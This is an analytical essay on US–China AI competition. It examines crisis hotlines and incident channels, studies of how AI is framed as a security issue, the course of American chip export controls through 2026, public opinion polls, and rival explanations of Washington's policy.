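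In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and of unidentified objects on their missile warning systems. Ruhl proposed in Lawfare that Washington and Beijing use this agreement and the US–Soviet hotline as models for AI, partly because neither would require them to settle the dispute over chips. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for encounters between US and Soviet warships. Horowitz thinks it only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

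The effects of these measures are hard to judge because nobody can observe the crises that would have occurred without them. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines, calls their effectiveness highly uncertain and notes that no government has used one to limit or end a nuclear war. Many existing hotlines might not survive the start of such a war.

China's record is another reason for caution. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, its military left the defense hotline with Washington unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and during the balloon incident the next year. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that Beijing values negotiating these channels as a way to repair relations, so Washington should expect less of them in a crisis. The two countries' regular talks on safety at sea are a more encouraging precedent. In *Establishing a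 U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

AI incidents would be harder to report than most Cold War incidents. When two warships collide, both navies know it, but a government may not know that an AI agent has broken into its network, or who sent it. Horowitz points out that it is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident. The secrecy of AI laboratories and the role of private companies add to the difficulty.

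A channel could therefore help most with the danger of hasty decisions, if officials used it quickly and believed what they heard. It would do little to reassure a government that feared for its submarines. Regular and honest reports might ease the fear of a decisive lead by making each side more confident that the other was showing restraint. In the game above, that confidence can be enough to prevent a race. But the reports would not help if leaders already preferred a sole lead to mutual restraint.

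## Does the security framing explain the policy?

Leaders who believe that whoever wins in AI will dominate the world have reason to race no matter what their rival does. These beliefs come partly from how officials, companies and experts describe AI. But a government can also use security language to justify a decision it made for other reasons, so the language alone does not show that the security framing shaped American policy.

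Most research on this question studies texts, which are better evidence of how people argued than of why they acted. A stronger test is whether the security framing predicts decisions that lobbying, trade bargaining or a real military threat would not predict.

### Does official language match the controls?

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 "speech acts" by American government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and news media. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", counted how often each code appeared, noted which codes appeared together, and then interpreted the passages in context.

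They distinguished two ways of treating AI as a security issue. A speaker using threat language names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action. A speaker using risk language describes more diffuse future harms and calls for precautions and regulation. Two official documents show the contrast:

| Document | Share of codes: "militarization" | Share of codes: "regulation" |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | 1.60% | 20.32% |
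| National Security Commission on AI, interim report, 2019 | 10.67% | 3.34% |

The commission's report also referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from the two institutions' mandates. Threat language was more common in Trump's first term than under Biden, but they had too few documents to tell whether the change of president was the cause.

These results make it harder to explain export controls by official language. Biden signed the executive order on October 30, 2023, the same month that BIS tightened its chip rules, but the order alone would have led a reader to expect a milder policy toward China. The study describes language and does not test its effect on policy, and none of the documents it cites is an export-control rule. The counts also depend on a document's subject. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the codes in the Congressional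 Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, whose topic made discussion of the armed forces almost unavoidable.

He and Heeks reviewed 62 publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", all from 2024 or earlier, along with selected policy documents. They traced the phrase to an October 2018 Wired article and concluded that the securitization of AI was largely responsible for the "AI cold war" narrative. Critics of the narrative say that it exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves the interests of technology companies and defense contractors, and encourages the militarization its proponents warn about. Some compare it to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on Soviet leads that did not exist.

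The review collects these arguments but does not test them, and because it searched for a single phrase, it leaves out scholars who discuss the rivalry in other words. Some of the evidence is also out of date. One work the review cites counted 61 notable machine-learning models from the United States and 15 from China, but by autumn 2026 the best Chinese models were only about half a year behind. The claim of exaggeration is more convincing for computing power, where China is still far behind.

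### When Chinese buyers became hard to tell apart

Kot's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, looks for the cause of the controls in China's economy. Its central idea is "distinguishability", or how easily a foreign government can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. This depends partly on the technology, but Kot argues that it also depends on how much control a state has over private companies and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. As these ties grow closer, foreign officials find it harder to trust a civilian buyer, so they tighten restrictions.

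Kot tested this by tracing the history of American controls on China. After the Tiananmen Square killings, Washington stopped selling arms to China but kept selling dual-use goods to civilians there, so it had to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones. A 1996 rule let Chinese civilians buy computers without a license that were more than three times as fast as those the military could buy without one. A 2007 rule confirmed the general policy of approving exports for civilian use and refusing those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As late as 2020, 97.9% of the $22.6 billion in controlled dual-use exports to China went without a license.

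Under Xi, the Chinese government promoted military-civil fusion and tightened its control over private business. The number of Chinese organizations on the Entity List for supporting military uses in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025, and this increase accounted for about two-thirds of all new Chinese listings. In October 2022, BIS went further and restricted chip exports to the whole country, citing military-civil fusion as one reason.

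The thesis explains the nationwide scope of that rule better than the studies of language do. But it covers only one country, and Kot acknowledges that a general fear of China could have caused both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies cannot be trusted. The ideal test would compare two periods when hostility was equal but Chinese buyers were easier to tell apart in one than in the other, and Kot doubts that such periods exist.

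Distinguishability is also partly a matter of interpretation, so it and framing are not fully competing explanations. According to official Chinese figures, fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. An American official could see that as a small problem or as the start of a large one.

The difficulty of telling Chinese civilian users from military ones may explain why the controls became nationwide, but it cannot explain why they loosened after Kot finished the thesis in May 2025. Washington reversed its ban on the H20 that July. In January 2026 it returned to judging H200 buyers case by case, which resembles its policy in the 1990s. There is no sign that civilian and military users had become easier to tell apart in the meantime.

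### The race argument at home

Security language has also affected debates about rules for American AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Its evidence comes from speeches, congressional hearings and companies' March 2025 comments to the White House on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that state AI laws could hurt the economy and undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models, also partly on security grounds.

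Abiri argues that the same reasoning weakens international agreements, which end up as statements of principle because no government wants to slow down first. He finds a similar pattern in China, where regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI in July 2023 but kept security assessments and strict rules on content. He concedes that the evidence of Beijing's motives is circumstantial because its deliberations are secret.

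Abiri shows convincingly that companies and politicians used the race with China as an argument against regulation. It is less clear that this argument decided the outcome, since companies have commercial reasons to oppose rules and the Trump administration might have cut them anyway. The argument has also failed at least once. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but the ban did not become law.

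People have used the same security argument for opposite policies. AI developers cited competition with China to ask for fewer rules at home, while members of Congress cited it to demand stricter rules on exports. Nvidia cited it to defend selling chips to China. A policymaker's view of AI as a security issue is therefore a weak predictor of which policy he or she will support.

### What the public accepts

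Securitization depends on an audience, and the American public is one possible audience. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. It also found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

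The belief that China is ahead conflicts with model tests, estimates of computing power, and the views of Chinese defense experts. A review of these experts' articles, cited by He and Heeks, found that most saw serious obstacles to military AI in China and expected the United States to stay ahead. Talk of a race may have given Americans an exaggerated idea of Chinese progress, but the Pew figures do not show where people got it.

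Chip controls are popular. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 64% of likely voters wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips when national security requires it, while 25% preferred to maximize exports. The institute campaigns on AI policy, and its question assumed that security might require restrictions. American Compass, a conservative think tank, also found widespread opposition to exporting advanced AI chips to China. But only 54% of its respondents, and 39% of Democrats, considered winning the AI race very or somewhat important, so some people evidently oppose selling the chips without caring much about the race.

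Americans are much less willing to give up regulation at home. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found that a majority favored cooperation and engagement with Beijing, so support for chip controls does not imply hostility to China in general.

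The public seems to have accepted the security argument for chips but not for the whole field of AI. These polls came years after the first controls, so they cannot show that public acceptance made those controls possible. There is even less evidence about experts. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI applications put more weight on American leadership, but those people are not necessarily experts on export controls.

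### Testing the rival explanations

Four other explanations could account for what Washington did. Each predicts something different from the framing, at least in principle:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Security framing | Officials exempt the controls from ordinary consultation and bargaining |
| Chinese military capability | Controls tighten as the danger grows and loosen only if it shrinks |
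| Commercial lobbying | Controls loosen where influential companies would lose sales |
| Trade bargaining | Controls change when China can offer or withhold something, such as rare earths |
| Disputes between agencies | Policy depends on which department is in charge, with delays and sudden changes |

The nationwide chip rule of October 2022 fits the security framing well. BIS skipped advance consultation, accepted that American companies would lose sales, and made no known demand of Beijing in return. The rule also fits concern about real Chinese capabilities, but BIS's most specific evidence, about two supercomputers, was seven years old. That evidence explains why officials were worried better than it explains why they acted when they did.

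Bargaining best explains the H20 reversal of July 2025, because Lutnick said the sales were part of the deal over magnets. Lobbying probably helped. Republican Senator John Kennedy said in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) that he thought "some CEOs talked the president into it". A change in the military danger does not explain the reversal, because only three months earlier the government had warned that H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

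Lobbying explains the H200 sales better than bargaining does. Nvidia wanted the sales, while Beijing told Chinese companies to pause their orders, which would be strange if China had bargained for the chips. Military capability is again a poor explanation, since BIS approved sales to companies that the Pentagon had linked to the Chinese military.

At the September 2026 talks, Greer refused to discuss security-related export controls, as one would expect if the security framing explains the policy. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that Greer also described a plan to ease trade in "non-sensitive" goods, such as consumer products and farm goods. American officials were separating the goods they would bargain over from those they would not. But they had already treated one security-related control as negotiable when they suspended the affiliates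 rule in 2025.

A dispute between agencies best explains the timing of the November 2026 rule on remote access. Anonymous officials told Axios that Trump had approved action in May, August and November against suspected chip smuggling, but that the Commerce Department kept delaying it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*. Lutnick reportedly warned that such action would "start a trade war with China", so concern about bargaining was part of the dispute. The department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

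Trump did not clearly take a side in public. Horsley (2026) reported in *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports* that, on the day the rule was announced, Trump said one view in his cabinet was "you don't want to insult China" and the other was to "do what you have to do", and that he could not call either right or wrong. With the president undecided, much depends on which department prevails. The security argument still explains the direction of the rule, because the departments that prevailed wanted to keep computing power from China.

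The evidence on lobbying is incomplete. A person familiar with BIS's investigation of Megaspeed denied that Nvidia had intervened in it, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Congress may uncover more evidence. Two senior Democrats have demanded that Lutnick preserve records of Nvidia export decisions, and he has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

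### Looser controls, same language

BIS cited national security both when it restricted advanced chips in 2022 and when it eased the restrictions in 2026, so the security framing cannot explain why the policy changed. The framing helps explain why Washington had nationwide chip controls, but bargaining, lobbying and disputes between agencies better explain how it used them.

The unchanged language is also weak evidence that beliefs have not changed, because the law lets officials cite security whether they block a sale or approve it. A White House spokesman defending the H20 sales told Semafor that keeping the most advanced technology from adversaries and leading the world in AI were "not mutually exclusive" goals.

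The framing may still have limited how far officials could relax export controls. They kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips off limits and required H200 buyers to screen their customers. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that officials were still likely to refuse sales linked to military or intelligence programs. An administration that regarded AI chips as ordinary goods would have had little reason to impose these restrictions.

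The framing also gave officials more freedom. Once Congress and the courts accept that a subject is a national security matter, a president can tighten a control, relax it or charge for an exception with little outside review. Trump used a national security power to impose the 25% tariff on H200s, so that the government would profit from sales it had earlier prohibited on security grounds.

### Is the framing accurate, or does it fulfill itself?

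Defenders of the security framing can argue that it describes a real danger. The Chinese military buys AI from private companies, and Chinese leaders describe AI in strategic terms. In speeches that Abiri cites, Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips.

They can also argue that only a security argument was strong enough to overcome commercial interests. Before it took hold, nearly all controlled dual-use goods went to China without a license, and when the second Trump administration gave more weight to trade and sales, it loosened the controls. The controls seem to have had some effect. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lacked computing power partly because of them. He also cited a shortage of money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in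 AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Treating AI as a national security issue does not always harm other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that if Washington makes AI companies protect their models from Chinese theft, this also keeps the models from terrorists. They note that governments gave up biological weapons programs for their own security before negotiating a treaty. This argument is more persuasive for dangers that the United States and China share, such as losing control of an AI system, than for chip controls, which are meant to leave one country behind.

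Critics reply that the framing helps create the threat it describes. If Washington treats every Chinese AI company as a possible arm of the military and cuts off its chips, Beijing has more reason to bring those companies under state direction. American officials can then cite this as proof that they were right. Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist cited by He and Heeks, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security issue to mobilize local governments, companies and the public, and that each country's securitization of AI reinforces the other's.

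Some events since 2022 fit this account. Beijing has discouraged purchases of American chips, reserved most of its planned data-center spending for domestic technology and copied features of American export controls. In Kot's terms, these policies make Chinese companies harder to distinguish from the state, which gives Washington more reason to restrict them.

The history is evidence against the broader claim. Kot traces the policy of using civilian industry to strengthen the Chinese military to 2000. The policy grew out of Chinese officers' study of the American victory in the 1991 Gulf War. China's leaders made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2016, before Washington began to treat Chinese AI as a security threat. In its 2017 AI plan, the Chinese government already acknowledged its weakness in advanced chips.

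American policy therefore did not create China's interest in military AI or in making its own chips, but it probably sped up the work on chips. Whether it also increased Chinese military use of AI is unknown. The main studies of Chinese military contracts before and after October 2022 used different samples, so any rise or fall between them could be due to the choice of records.
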